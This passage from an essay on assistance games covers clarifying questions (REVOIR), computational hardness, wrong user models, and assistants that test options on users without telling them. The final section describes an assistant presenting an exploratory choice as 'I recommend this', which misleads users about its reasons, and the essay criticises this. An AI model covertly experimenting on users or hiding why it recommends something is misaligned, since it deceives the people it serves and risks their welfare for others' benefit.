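Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their approach with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in such a game. They suggest extending the approach to chat, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the hidden task was completed. CollabLLM's training on simulated conversations already comes close to this.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply assistance games to conversation without any training. Their method, REVOIR, compares two values at each turn:

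- Acting: the expected reward now, plus the expected reward after any correction, minus the effort of correcting
- Asking: the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the effort of asking and answering

REVOIR asks a question only if it calculates that asking first has a higher value than answering at once. On a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, it often calculated that asking had no advantage. Reasoning models that weren't given this calculation asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped.

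### Hard games and wrong models

Assistance games are too hard to solve exactly for realistic tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game can be reduced to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, which is much easier to solve than the general two-player problem but still very hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a simpler repeated game, in which the person acts and the assistant responds in each round. Even this game has about 30 billion pairs of strategies when there are ten possible preferences and each player has five actions.

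They give an efficient algorithm whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems now considered hard. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which ordinary users will not do.

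An assistant can be useful without being optimal. AssistanceZero isn't guaranteed to be optimal, but it helped real people with a far larger game. REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead.

A more serious difficulty is that the assistant needs a model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with other preferences. For example, "that's fine" is much weaker evidence of approval from someone who never complains than from someone who complains freely. An assistant that takes every polite "fine" about plan Y at face value becomes certain that the user isn't type A and has no reason to ask again, even when it is wrong.

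An assistant with a wrong model of its user can be worse than no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning their own preferences. An assistant that accounted for this learning improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed people already knew their preferences and made only occasional mistakes sometimes left them worse off than having no help.

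Better models of people are the obvious remedy, and they may not need much data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Models that pursued the goal as well as possible built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. A model that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning matched people's speed, and the assistants trained with it performed best. The researchers also tested each assistant with simulated people it had not trained with, which can show whether it relies too heavily on one model. However, a conversation allows many more responses than a grid of blocks, so 18 sessions would probably not be enough to model people in dialogue.

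A network can behave well in every situation its training covers without tracking its uncertainty about the user. REVOIR partly avoids this problem by writing out its hypotheses and their weights so that a developer can inspect them, but these still come from a language model, which can be wrong.

### Testing options on people without telling them

When an assistant asks a question, the user can see that it is gathering information and can refuse to answer. An assistant can also make a trial recommendation, chosen partly to see how the user reacts. Because this looks like any other recommendation, the user takes part in an experiment without knowing it.

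This matters little when the trial is also the best choice for that user. In the four-type example, an assistant that tries Y would do so even if it could learn nothing from the reaction. Posterior sampling is harder to defend here because it gives X to a quarter of users, each of whom has a 25% chance of benefiting from X but would have a 75% chance with Y. If the assistant tells these users "I recommend this", it misleads them about why it chose X.

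The benefit of exploring may also go to other users. Cao and colleagues' system pools ratings from all users to estimate how good each hotel is, and its bonus for uncertainty favours hotels with few ratings. A guest who tries a little-known hotel risks a bad night, while later guests benefit most from what the system learns. A guest can reasonably agree to help others this way, but only if they know about it.

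A developer can check whether the assistant would make the same recommendation if it could not observe the result. If not, the assistant should say that it is unsure and that the user's reaction will guide later suggestions. Showing two options side by side lets users see the comparison, but they may not realise that the assistant included one of them mainly to learn from it. Where a mistake could do lasting harm, the assistant should ask before it tries anything, not just mention that it is unsure.

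Telling people that an assistant is learning has little downside and may make their feedback more useful, because it gives them a reason to correct the assistant instead of politely saying that everything was fine. In the paperclip example, the person accepts a slightly worse result in their own work to teach the robot, which makes sense only because they know the robot is watching.
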